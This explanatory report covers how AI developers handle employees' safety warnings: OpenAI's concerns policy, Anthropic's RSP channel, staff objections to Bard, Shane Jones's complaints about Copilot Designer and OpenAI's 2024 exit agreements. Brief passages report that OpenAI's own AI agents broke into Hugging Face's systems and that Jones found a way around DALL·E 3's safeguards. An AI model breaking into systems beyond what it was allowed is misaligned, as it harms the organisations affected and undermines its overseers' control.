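# How AI developers respond when their own staff report safety problems

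## How a safety report is supposed to move through an AI company

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI develop frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. The people who build and test these models are often the first to notice that a model behaves dangerously or that their employer has skipped a precaution it promised to take. Since 2023, employees of several developers have taken such warnings to managers, executives, boards, regulators and, in some cases, the public. The companies' responses have varied widely, and so has how much outsiders could learn about them.

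A safety report is a warning from an employee or contractor that one of the company's models, products or practices could cause harm or breaks the company's safety rules. Internal escalation means passing that warning up from a manager to safety staff, executives or the board. Several developers have written procedures for this. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy is the fullest one published, and much of what outsiders know about how a report is supposed to move through a company comes from it.

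OpenAI (2024) published the first version of its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, after criticism of the agreements that barred departing staff from disparaging the company. The current version, OpenAI (2026), is dated 12 January 2026. It runs to 13 pages, up from three, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies. AIWI had sent OpenAI a critique of the older version, though OpenAI told it that a revision was already under way. Reporters were still citing the January version in October 2026, for instance in Diario TI's *OpenAI despide a tres empleados y alega manejo indebido de información sensible*.

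### What counts as a safety report

OpenAI defines an "AI Safety Concern" as any good-faith concern that its models, products or services could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society. Its examples include a model that gives unsafe or misleading answers, weak defences against a known kind of misuse, gaps in red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a model to find its faults) and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Good faith requires a reasonable belief that the concern needs further attention, but not proof. Anyone who raises a concern they know is false loses the policy's protection.

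Researchers at these companies argue about risk all the time, and most of those arguments are not safety reports. Two people may disagree about whether a test for deception in a model measures anything useful. Their disagreement becomes a safety report when one of them warns that the company is about to release a model based on that test and that harm could follow. To tell the two apart, OpenAI asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, on sound reasoning and after real debate. If they did, disagreement alone does not, in OpenAI's view, mean that something has gone wrong. This is a sensible way to keep ordinary disagreements from becoming compliance cases, but it also makes it easier for the company to dismiss an employee whose objection was correct.

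A leak can have the same content as a safety report but differs in who receives it. An engineer who sends Compliance test results showing a dangerous flaw has made a report. If she sends them to a journalist, she has probably made an unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to a third party, which OpenAI lists as misconduct. OpenAI does tell staff that they may go to a public authority whenever they like. Disclosures to third-party evaluators, outside organisations that a developer lets examine its models or safety practices, are harder to classify. OpenAI says that many of its researchers work with such organisations, but its confidentiality rules still govern what they may share.

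OpenAI treats complaints about working conditions, such as bullying, discrimination or an unsafe office, as possible misconduct, which it handles quite differently from AI safety concerns. One person can raise both kinds of complaint. If a manager demotes an engineer for warning about a model, her warning is an AI safety concern, but her complaint about the demotion is an allegation of retaliation (punishment for making a report), which OpenAI classes as misconduct.

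### One report, step by step

Suppose this engineer works at OpenAI and finds, two weeks before launch, that a filter meant to stop a model from helping with computer break-ins fails on a whole class of requests.

The engineer tells her manager. OpenAI prefers that staff raise safety concerns this way, in ordinary discussions of research, product development and launches, because judging them takes a lot of context. It expects managers to listen, take the matter seriously and escalate promptly. At this stage, nobody opens an investigation and OpenAI sets no deadline. The decision presumably stays with whoever runs the launch, and the engineer hears about it in conversation, if at all.

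The employee's manager may bring in the staff who test the model's safeguards, or the security team if the flaw is in the company's own systems. These specialists can reproduce the flaw and judge how serious it is. The Raising Concerns Policy does not specify whether they can delay a launch.

The engineer can go to the Compliance team at any time, without first exhausting the ordinary channels. She can write to Compliance directly or use the Integrity Line, a 24-hour service that takes anonymous reports. OpenAI opened the line in April 2024, according to the statement it published with the revised policy (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata that would identify the sender, and Compliance can ask her follow-up questions through the line without learning her name.

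Compliance then reviews the concern with subject-matter experts. AIWI found it unclear whether these experts work for OpenAI or come from outside. The review is meant only to establish whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with sufficient information. If Compliance concludes that the matter is a business or policy decision and that the appropriate people took part in it, the review can end there, without anyone determining whether the engineer was right about the filter. OpenAI says the process is "not considered a formal investigation".

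If Compliance thinks the concern should go higher, it may take it to senior leadership or to the internal Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's leadership can override the group. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compared nine developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) and recommended that the company remove this power.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board sits above the executives. Compliance may send a concern to the committee "as appropriate", and the policy leaves that judgement to Compliance and its experts. The policy does not say that the engineer can take her case to the committee herself. AIWI looked for an appeal procedure, or a direct path to the committee for a reporter who disagrees with the outcome, and found neither. Compliance tells her when the review has concluded. OpenAI warns that because people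 can disagree about safety in good faith, it may not resolve every concern to the employee's complete satisfaction.

An allegation of misconduct takes another course, and the gap between the two is the most important feature of OpenAI's procedure.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Where staff can take it | Manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, security investigators or the Integrity Line | Ordinary work discussions first; Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time |
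| Who examines it | An investigation team, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security | Compliance, with subject-matter experts |
| The question | Did someone break the law or a company policy? | Are the right people deciding on sufficient information? |
| Stated deadlines | Acknowledgement within 2 business days, as an aim; an update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances | None |
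| Board body it may reach | Audit Committee | Safety and Security Committee |
| What the reporter hears | That OpenAI has resolved the issue, and as much about the outcome as privacy and law allow | That the review has concluded |

AIWI welcomed the deadlines as one of the main improvements on the 2024 text, but they appear only under the policy's heading for misconduct. OpenAI may well apply them to safety concerns in practice, but the policy does not explicitly guarantee an answer within 30 days to an engineer worried about a model.

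The same event can be reported as a safety concern or as misconduct. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, but it counts an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct. An engineer who writes that her team has not run a required test has raised a safety concern. If she adds that the team's leader knew the test was required and chose to skip it, she has alleged misconduct, and the company should then conduct interviews, review documents and reach a finding. Few people writing such a report shortly before a launch will know that alleging intent changes how the company should handle it.

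OpenAI's ban on retaliation covers both sorts of report. It prohibits dismissal, demotion and subtler treatment, such as a pattern of isolating someone who spoke up. Honest feedback and performance management do not count as retaliation. An exception like this is hard to avoid, since a person who files a report may also do poor work, but any argument about a manager's motive will start with whether the exception applies. OpenAI may check on the person 30 to 45 days after it closes a case about retaliation, harassment or discrimination.

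OpenAI's staff may report to any public authority without telling the company first. OpenAI names the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the National Labor Relations Board and Congress, among others, as well as the California Attorney General's hotline, which accepts reports of potentially catastrophic safety issues. The permission does not extend to the press. OpenAI acknowledges only in an appendix on the European Union that the law may protect disclosure to the media or civil-society groups in limited circumstances, such as when an internal report has brought no appropriate action in the time the law allows. Current and former employees may not reveal trade secrets except in a protected disclosure, a report for which the law forbids the employer to punish the person who made it. Legal protection depends on who receives the report. AIWI points out that, under the US Supreme Court's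 *Digital Realty* ruling, the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation does not cover people who report inside the company but not to the SEC.

### What the other developers publish

Anthropic has published a procedure for reporting possible breaches of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), which sets rules for matching safeguards to the capabilities of its models. An earlier version of the policy committed the company to maintaining a Responsible Scaling Officer and setting up a process for staff to notify that officer anonymously of possible breaches. By January 2026 Anthropic had also released a separate "RSP Noncompliance and Anti-Retaliation Policy". According to AIWI, Anthropic wrote it for employees and board members, though research partners and organisations that evaluate its models seem able to use the channel too, and anonymous reports go through a tool called NAVEX. AIWI stresses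 that this is not a complete whistleblowing policy. Anthropic handles other breaches of law, and misconduct unrelated to the RSP, under policies that it had not made public. As for speaking outside the company, the Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024.

When a reporting channel covers only breaches of a single document, its scope depends on what that document commits the company to do. Anthropic weakened its commitments to pause development in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the Future of Life Institute has asked it to reverse the change. An employee who thinks Anthropic should pause therefore has a weaker rule to cite, and a report that would once have alleged a breach may now be only an opinion about strategy.

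Little is public about how Google, Meta and xAI handle safety reports from staff. In January 2026 AIWI listed all three (Google through its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind) as companies that had yet to publish their whistleblowing policies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) had classed Google DeepMind and Meta as having made fragments public. Google DeepMind's fragment was the group-wide code of conduct of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Meta had published its full harassment policy and a code of conduct that refers to a whistleblowing policy, and it had an integrity line for reports. Outsiders cannot learn from these general rules how either company would examine a warning about a model, or who would do it. The institute's 2026 index also found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executive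 leadership.

Meta went to arbitration over a memoir about the company by Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook. It claimed that she had violated a non-disparagement agreement, a contract term that forbids a person to criticise the company. An emergency ruling barred her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta, and she faces a penalty of 50,000 dollars for each breach. Her case did not begin with a warning about an AI model, but staff who are considering giving such a warning will have noticed it. The institute's reviewers found Meta's policy reasonable as written, but thought that Meta undermined it by enforcing the agreement.

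xAI appears to have told the institute in 2025 that it had a policy which it did not publish, to judge by the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). It does not appear among the companies that answered the survey for the 2026 index, so outsiders now have less recent information about xAI's procedure than about those of its main American rivals. Neither AIWI's January assessment nor the institute's index covers Microsoft.

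When AIWI campaigned for AI companies to release their whistleblowing policies, one company, which The Information did not name, sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

### What a company can do with a report

A company can do nothing about a report. This is not always a failing, because the employee may be mistaken or someone else may already have dealt with the problem. The company can also hold an internal review, meaning any inquiry that it runs itself and does not have to publish the findings of, and then take no further action. Outsiders cannot tell these two responses apart, because neither is visible to them.

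A quiet fix is a change a company makes internally without announcing it. One example at OpenAI is known only because people talked to reporters. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, five people told Reuters that concerns about overly wide access to internal documents and weak checks on some software tools had reached OpenAI's executives and board. One source said that in August 2026 the company moved about a quarter of the engineers responsible for its production systems to security work. OpenAI responds that it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems with restricted access. The reassignment looks like a response to the staff's warnings, but it also came weeks after OpenAI's own AI agents (systems that carry out tasks autonomously) had broken into the software company Hugging Face. The available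 accounts do not establish which prompted it.

Public action is a step that people outside the company can see, such as disclosing an incident, notifying an authority, changing a product or delaying a release. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed what its agents had done in recent months and notified organisations whose systems they had affected. Those organisations can confirm that they received a notice and compare it with their own records.

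Outsiders can test a public commitment only later, because it is a promise about future conduct. Companies often announce actions and commitments together. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports on an essay of 30 November 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei wrote that the company had decided to delay the first phase of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, and that it planned to move more than 100 additional engineers to its safety team. OpenAI said the same day that it had taken a similar step with its next flagship model. The transfer of engineers is a commitment. The delay counts as a public action, but a weak one, because only people inside the company can see when a training run starts, while customers can see when a product is late.

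The company can also discipline the person who made the report. Whether this is retaliation depends on the reason, which the two sides usually dispute. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three employees who worked on safety, saying they had violated policies on handling sensitive information. The three disputed this, and one of them, Mikita Balesni, called the stated reason a pretext. OpenAI also said it agreed with the recommendations in the letter the three had published. Because a company can accept a warning and also dismiss the people who gave it, it helps to record what happened to the problem separately from what happened to the person who reported it.

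### Why companies keep reviews private

Companies have some good reasons not to publish what an internal review finds. The most obvious is security. A report that a filter fails on a certain class of requests also shows people how to get past it, so publishing the report before engineers fix the filter helps attackers more than anyone else. The same is true of a list of internal systems that too many employees can open.

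Trade secrets are another reason for confidentiality. A thorough explanation of why a model misbehaved may have to describe how the company trained it, and competitors would want that information. OpenAI also cites national security, saying that its technology's implications for the United States are a reason to keep secrets confidential. That argument is harder to assess because it could apply to almost any technical detail, and the company decides where it applies.

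Another reason not to publish a report is the privacy of the people involved. In a small team, the details of an anonymous report may be enough to identify its author, and a person accused of breaking a safety rule has an interest in keeping the accusation out of print until someone has tested it. OpenAI gave a similar reason in October 2026, after it fired three safety researchers. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said that it generally keeps individual employment matters private, and that its investigation had found a breach of trust going beyond what the researchers' letter described. Privacy protected the people concerned, but it also protected the company's account of them, because readers could not see the evidence and the researchers could not answer the claim point by point in public.

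These reasons apply equally to a poor review. A company that examined a report thoroughly and one that only glanced at it can both truthfully say that they conducted a review and cannot discuss it. It would help a little if companies published how many reports they received, how long they took to handle them and how many led to a change, since totals can be published without exposing a flaw or a name. The 2025 campaign text *Call on AI Companies* found that no major AI company published such figures. In its January 2026 assessment, AIWI noted that OpenAI's revised policy still contained no commitment to report regularly on the system to the board, employees or the public.

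The other remedy is to let outsiders read the confidential material. In his November essay, Amodei argued for independent auditors with "employee-like access" to AI companies, and wrote that without them the public can hardly trust what the companies say about their own safety. OpenAI had already done something similar in one case, when it let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, examine internal records of the break-in at Hugging Face. METR published an account of its findings.

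## Warnings about products at Google and Microsoft, 2023 to 2024

Employees of Google and Microsoft warned their companies about AI products before OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy. Google's staff tested the Bard chatbot before its public launch in March 2023, and some of them urged the company not to release it, but Google went ahead. At Microsoft, an engineer named Shane Jones spent the winter of 2023–24 trying to persuade the company to withdraw an image generator. Microsoft kept it on the market but eventually blocked some of the prompts Jones had complained about.

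### The launch of Bard

Most of what outsiders know about the warnings at Google comes from one Bloomberg investigation, published on 19 April 2023. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported on it the same day, and Insurance Journal reprinted the full text as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). The investigation draws on accounts from 18 current and former workers and on internal documents, including screenshots of staff discussions.

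The employees said Google had been slow to offer the public a chatbot, partly out of caution. That changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In December Google's senior leaders declared a "code red" and, according to the employees, decided that the public might forgive flaws in new products if Google called them experiments. The same month Jen Gennai, the company's AI governance lead, called a meeting of the responsible innovation group, which she managed. The group's job was to uphold Google's AI principles, and it would have to judge Bard's risks. Google scored its products' readiness in several categories. Some, such as child safety, still required 100 per cent, but Gennai told the group that 80 or 85 per cent might be enough to launch a product when it came to "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias.

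Shortly before Bard's launch, Google asked employees to try the chatbot. One called it "a pathological liar" and another called it "cringe-worthy". When one employee asked how to land a plane, Bard regularly gave advice that would have led to a crash. Another wrote that its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee posted in an internal message group: "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

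In March, members of Gennai's own team produced a risk evaluation as part of their work and submitted it to her, whereas the earlier post had 7,000 readers but possibly no one obliged to answer it. People with knowledge of the events told Bloomberg that the team judged Bard unready for release because it might do harm, and that Gennai overruled them. Google opened Bard to the public soon afterwards and called it an experiment.

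Gennai gave Bloomberg a different account, saying the decision was not hers alone. She said that after her team's evaluation she had "added to the list of potential risks from the reviewers" and passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders from product, research and business. According to Gennai, those leaders then judged it appropriate to go ahead with a limited experimental launch, with continued model training, stronger guardrails and suitable disclaimers.

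Both versions agree that the team submitted an evaluation, Gennai handled it and Google launched Bard. Gennai spoke of a list of risks, but the statement Bloomberg quoted does not make clear whether senior leaders also received her reviewers' conclusion that Bard was not ready. If they did, they knowingly rejected their specialists' advice, which they were entitled to do and can be asked to defend. If they received only the list, the advice against launching was lost during internal escalation. Bloomberg did not reproduce the evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell which happened.

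Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority, and its spokesperson Brian Gabriel said it was continuing to invest in the teams that apply its AI principles. The responsible AI team had lost at least three people, including its head of governance and programmes, in the layoffs of January 2023, though those cuts affected about 12,000 workers across Google and its parent company. In their quoted remarks, neither Gabriel nor Gennai addressed the answers about aircraft and diving. Some people inside Google defended the launch, believing that the company had run sufficient safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

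Bloomberg's sources also gave reasons why a warning might have had little effect at Google in those months. Staff responsible for the safety of new products said they had been told not to get in the way of the generative AI tools in development. Two employees said ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary except for research papers, Google Cloud's deals and products, and sensitive areas such as biometrics or children. Google presented new guidelines for internal mailing lists as a way to reduce toxicity, but several employees saw them as a means of policing speech. More than a dozen traced the change to the departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's ethical AI team until the company pushed them out in December 2020 and February 2021. These are the impressions of people unhappy enough to talk to a reporter, but there were many of them and they worked in different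 parts of the company.

After Bard launched, anyone could check the warnings about its accuracy by asking it questions. The warnings about harm are harder to assess. Bloomberg reported no cases of people harmed by following Bard's advice, and a chatbot may give very wrong instructions for landing a plane without anyone ever needing to use them.

### What Jones reported, and when

Jones was a principal software engineering lead who had been at Microsoft for about six years. The systems he criticised were DALL·E 3, OpenAI's model for turning written requests (prompts) into pictures, and Copilot Designer, Microsoft's product built on that model and previously called Bing Image Creator. He worked on neither. GZERO Media described him as a red-teamer "tasked with testing this technology", but Jones called the testing personal and independent research, and Microsoft said he was not on any of its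 dedicated red teams.

On 1 December 2023 Jones told his managers that he had found a way around some of DALL·E 3's safeguards against harmful images. They told him to enter it in Report It Now, Microsoft's internal system for security incidents. According to Jones's reply to GeekWire, the people who ran the system answered the same day that the problem did not seem to affect Microsoft's corporate network or user accounts. They suggested that he submit feedback on OpenAI's website, and closed the case. He sent OpenAI the details on 9 December and says he heard nothing back.

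On the morning of 14 December, Jones published an open letter on LinkedIn urging the board of OpenAI's non-profit to suspend DALL·E 3. Microsoft had an observer on that board, so he told his managers about the letter straight away. Jones (2024) describes what followed in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, a letter to Microsoft's directors with his earlier letters attached. His manager called to say that the legal department demanded that he delete the post at once and would email its reasons very soon. Jones deleted it. He says no reasons came, although he asked repeatedly over the next month. In the statements that reporters quoted, Microsoft did not deny making the request. It said it had recommended its internal channels so that it could test his concerns before he made them public.

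In late January 2024, sexually explicit fake images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on social media. The technology site 404 Media traced them to online groups where people used Microsoft Designer. On 30 January, Jones wrote to Senators Patty Murray and Maria Cantwell, Representative Adam Smith, and Washington State's attorney general, Bob Ferguson. He called the Swift images an example of the abuse he had worried about, and accused Microsoft of trying to silence him.

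Microsoft and OpenAI now responded publicly for the first time. Microsoft told GeekWire that it had investigated Jones's report and found that his techniques "did not bypass our safety filters" in any of its image products. OpenAI said much the same about its own systems, and that it had looked into the report as soon as it received it. Jones did not describe the technique in his published letters, so outsiders could not repeat the test. There is also no evidence that the people who made the Swift images used his method.

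In February he met staff of the Senate's commerce committee. On February 14 he posted a long complaint on an internal Microsoft forum, where by his count it received more than 70,000 views. This time he wrote mainly about Copilot Designer and the images it produced from ordinary requests. The prompt "car accident" had produced an image of a woman in underwear kneeling in front of a car. "Pro choice" routinely produced images he found insensitive or alarming, and a prompt about teenagers playing assassins with assault rifles produced such images endlessly. He asked Microsoft to take the product down while it fixed these problems.

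On 6 March he wrote to a committee of Microsoft's board and to Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency. He sent the board committee a link to more than 200 images and asked for independent investigations into whether the legal department had interfered with OpenAI's board by making him delete his letter, why management kept selling products with known risks it had not disclosed, and whether Microsoft's process for reporting AI incidents worked. He told Khan that Microsoft had refused to withdraw the product and had then failed to add warnings or raise the Android app's age rating from "E for Everyone". The broadcaster CNBC was the first to report on the letters and produced similar images itself.

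By 8 March Microsoft had blocked the terms "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty" (slang for cannabis), according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024), which relayed CNBC's findings. The image generator also blocked requests for images of children or teenagers playing assassins with assault rifles, and it warned users that they could lose access after repeated violations.

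### Two accounts of the same channels

Microsoft gave TechTarget its fullest account of how it had treated Jones, which appears in *Microsoft whistleblower, OpenAI, the NYT, and ethical AI*. Some of that account fits with what Jones says.

| | Jones | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Use of internal channels | He reported to his managers and to Report It Now on 1 December, and later to the Office of Responsible AI | It has "robust internal reporting channels" and recommended that he use them |
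| Handling of the December report | Security staff closed it the same day and pointed him to OpenAI's website | A senior product leader passed his feedback to OpenAI, and Microsoft's own investigation found no bypass |
| Contact with him | Nobody had discussed his concerns with him by the evening of 30 January; he later met senior managers of Copilot Designer; the legal department never spoke to him | It arranged meetings with product leaders and responsible AI staff |
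| Whether his examples reached the product team | A senior leader told him that the Office of Responsible AI did not forward such reports | It encouraged him to create an anonymous ID so that the team could trace and reproduce his prompts |

Microsoft recommended using internal channels but never explained how that advice fit with its closing of the 1 December case. Jones quoted the reply that closed the case, and the company did not dispute the quotation. Most likely, the people who read the report were looking for attacks on Microsoft's network and had no category for a model that produces harmful images. Jones made the same point to the board. Microsoft had decades of practice in tracking security flaws from report to repair, but for AI problems he found only an email address that reached five employees. Reports sent there received no tracking number, and he knew of no promised response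 time.

Microsoft's defence also covers only part of what Jones reported. In December he warned about a way to bypass the product's filters, and Microsoft's finding that it did not work may well be correct. In February and March he complained that the product put sexual or violent content into pictures when nobody had asked for it, and CNBC's results supported him. The finding about the bypass does not answer that complaint, because typing "car accident" does not involve a bypass.

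The referral to OpenAI made more sense for the first problem than for the second. Jones told the Associated Press that the core issue lay in OpenAI's model, but that ChatGPT's own safeguards already dealt with many of the failures he saw in Copilot Designer (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). If he was right, Microsoft could have prevented many of those failures with its own filters.

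In late December, an artist, Josh McDuffie, showed that certain prompts made Microsoft's tool produce pictures such as the mutilated heads of well-known politicians. According to The Decoder, he said he had been reporting this to Microsoft for weeks without an answer. Mark Beccue, an analyst, told TechTarget that the tool had been available for some time, but he was not quite right that nobody else was describing the problem. McDuffie's experience suggests that Microsoft was slow to respond to reports about this product whoever sent them, which would make its silence towards Jones look more like neglect than hostility. But neglect doesn't explain the order to delete Jones's post, since somebody in the legal department acted on it within hours.

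### Did publicity cause the fix?

The dates give some support to the view that Microsoft ignored its engineer until the press embarrassed it. Jones had described two of the prompts, "pro choice" and the one about teenagers with rifles, in his internal post of 14 February, where he wrote that he had already reported the second. Both still worked three weeks later, when CNBC published its story. Microsoft blocked them within about two days.

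If Microsoft was going to block these prompts anyway at some point in the 60 days after Jones's post, and every day was equally likely, the chance that it would do so by coincidence in the two days after the story was 2 in 60, or about 3 per cent. The 60-day period is arbitrary, but the chance would be small for any period of several weeks.

The list of prompts is also evidence, because it includes Jones's request for teenagers playing assassins. A company tightening its filters in general would be unlikely to start there, so his testing almost certainly supplied at least part of the list. He had given the same examples to his colleagues, so the list alone does not show whether the engineers who made the change took them from his internal post or from the news.

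Microsoft credited neither Jones nor CNBC. In a statement quoted by Neowin, it said it was "continuously monitoring, making adjustments and putting additional controls in place". It had made such an adjustment before Jones reported anything. In November 2023 it blocked certain terms after people used the tool to make Disney-style images, according to the OECD incident monitor entry *Microsoft Restricts Bing AI After Disney-Inspired Copyright Violations* (2023). TechTarget doesn't give dates for the meetings or the anonymous ID. If they came before 6 March, the product team may already have been working on Jones's examples, and the publicity may only have brought the fix forward.

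The January changes are better evidence than the March ones that Microsoft responds to publicity. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* quotes the company as saying, "We are investigating these reports and are taking appropriate action to address them." By 29 January, SiliconANGLE (2024) was reporting stronger filtering of text prompts. Microsoft connected its action to the press reports, which it did not do in March. But the Swift scandal had drawn a response from the White House, and a company might react to that but ignore a technology story about an engineer's complaints.

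The events of 6 March also involved more than publicity. On that day, Microsoft's directors received a letter asking for three investigations, the FTC received another letter, and a national broadcaster reported on both. Any one of these could have prompted a call to the product team. Because they happened on the same day, the timing does not distinguish the effect of the press from that of the board or the FTC.

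Reporters retry the prompts they have written about and notice when a company blocks them, but nobody outside the company retries the prompts in an employee's unpublished report. If Microsoft had blocked a dozen other prompts in February because staff had complained, outsiders would probably never have heard of it. The fixes the public knows about will therefore mostly follow press coverage, even at a company that also acts on internal warnings. Microsoft could show what led to the March 2024 blocks by publishing when someone opened the task and the reason they recorded. Without that, the most reasonable reading is that Microsoft used Jones's work to decide what to block, and acted when it did because of the events of 6 March.

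Microsoft's fix was narrow. Jones had objected that the tool added harmful content to harmless requests, and Microsoft responded by blocking some of those requests. Users could no longer use the obvious words to request a harmless picture for either side of the abortion debate. The prompt "car accident" could still produce bodies with mutated faces, and CNBC could still generate images of Elsa, from Disney's *Frozen*, in front of wrecked buildings. The reports of 8 March mention no change to the age rating and no new warning about the risks Jones had listed.

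### What happened afterwards

In February 2024 Google paused image generation in Gemini, its renamed Bard chatbot, after users found that it drew historical figures inaccurately, for instance by showing people of colour as German soldiers of 1943. Jones cited the pause to Microsoft's board as an example to follow. It shows that a large company could switch off a feature quickly, but Google acted after a public outcry. Its own staff's objections to Bard a year earlier had brought no similar response. Bloomberg mentioned no official inquiry into the Bard launch.

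Microsoft did not withdraw Copilot Designer when Jones asked, and the tool was still available, with its new blocks, when reporters tested it on 8 March. Jones was still employed there when he wrote to the board, and that month's coverage mentions no dismissal or demotion. The FTC confirmed that it had received his letter but declined to say more. Neither the FTC nor Microsoft's board committee appears to have announced an inquiry or a finding in response. Later that year the FTC opened a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft, which Fortune's *Microsoft faces broad antitrust investigation from U.S. FTC* (2024) reported in November. It concerned businesses such as cloud computing and software licensing and had no known connection to Jones's complaint.

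## OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 demand for a right to warn

Shane Jones criticised Microsoft in public while he still worked there. People leaving OpenAI at about the same time had to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI withdrew these terms within a week after the press revealed them in May 2024. By then, former staff were asking for a broader freedom to warn outsiders about risks that no law yet covered.

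### How the exit papers worked

OpenAI pays its employees partly in equity, which vests (becomes theirs) on a schedule set in their contracts. Vox, which obtained hundreds of pages of the company's exit documents, reported that equity often makes up most of what an OpenAI employee expects to earn. Because the company was private, holders usually had to wait for it to organise a sale (a tender offer) before they could sell their equity.

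An employee who resigned received a separation letter and a general release, a contract giving up legal claims against OpenAI. The papers included a non-disparagement agreement with no end date, and even acknowledging that it existed was a breach. According to the letter, the employee had to sign within 60 days to keep any vested units. OpenAI offered nothing new in exchange, since the units already belonged to the employee.

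The deadline could be much shorter in practice. In two cases Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to read them, and a company representative replied that the signature was due within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity". Most people signed. When one former employee refused and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI changed the threat and told him it would exclude him from future tender offers, so he would have kept his units but might never have been able to sell them.

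The non-disparagement clause restrained safety reports because it covered even true statements. A former researcher who said that OpenAI had released a model too early could be in breach even if every fact behind that opinion was public. Former employees also could not mention the agreement, so outsiders could easily mistake their silence for satisfaction.

The non-disparagement clause was probably not the strongest restraint on former staff. Beth Barnes, who signed the release when she left OpenAI and later founded METR, wrote that fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions. She thought confidentiality agreements mattered more, as did a laboratory's informal power to stop collaborating with a critic or make life harder for the critic's colleagues. Anything she had learned inside the company was already confidential, so the clause further restricted only criticism based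 on public information, and dropping it would still not let former staff disclose their evidence.

### May 2024

In mid-May 2024 both leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team left the company. OpenAI had created the team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems far more intelligent than people. One of the leaders was Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist. As a board member he had voted in November 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he publicly regretted it after the staff revolted. In his farewell message he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system as capable as a person across most tasks), and he gave no warning.

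The other leader, Jan Leike, at first wrote only that he had resigned. He gave his reasons on 17 May, and Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported them the same day in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for some time, and he believed that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He added, in a passage quoted by CNBC, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and wrote that the company needed to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. By then, OpenAI had dissolved the team. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said it would integrate the team's work more deeply with its research teams, a change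 that had begun weeks earlier.

Leike's bluntness was unusual, and *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) explained why on the same day, describing the lifelong non-disparagement agreement and the threat to vested equity. OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources close to the company saw this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

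Altman apologised the next day. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision on cancelling equity, and said that he had not known about it and should have. Vox's second article, on 22 May, made it harder to believe that he had not known. It reported that Altman had signed incorporation documents dated 10 April 2023 that gave OpenAI wide powers to take back equity or block its sale, and that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a separation letter containing the 60-day threat. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked whether Altman's statement was inconsistent with his having signed the documents.

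Executives sign long documents without reading every clause, so Altman's account may be true. But Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team did catch this ~month ago". If so, OpenAI knew about it for weeks before Vox published, and none of the published accounts suggests that it told former employees in that time. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to employees about his knowledge and involvement. The accusation is unproven, and Markov had by then joined Anthropic, a competitor. His declaration accompanied a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

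OpenAI wrote to former employees on 23 May. According to CNBC, which saw the memo, the company said it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not the person had signed. It also said it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms, except in mutual agreements, where the company had also promised not to criticise the employee, and that it would remove the clause from its standard exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees.

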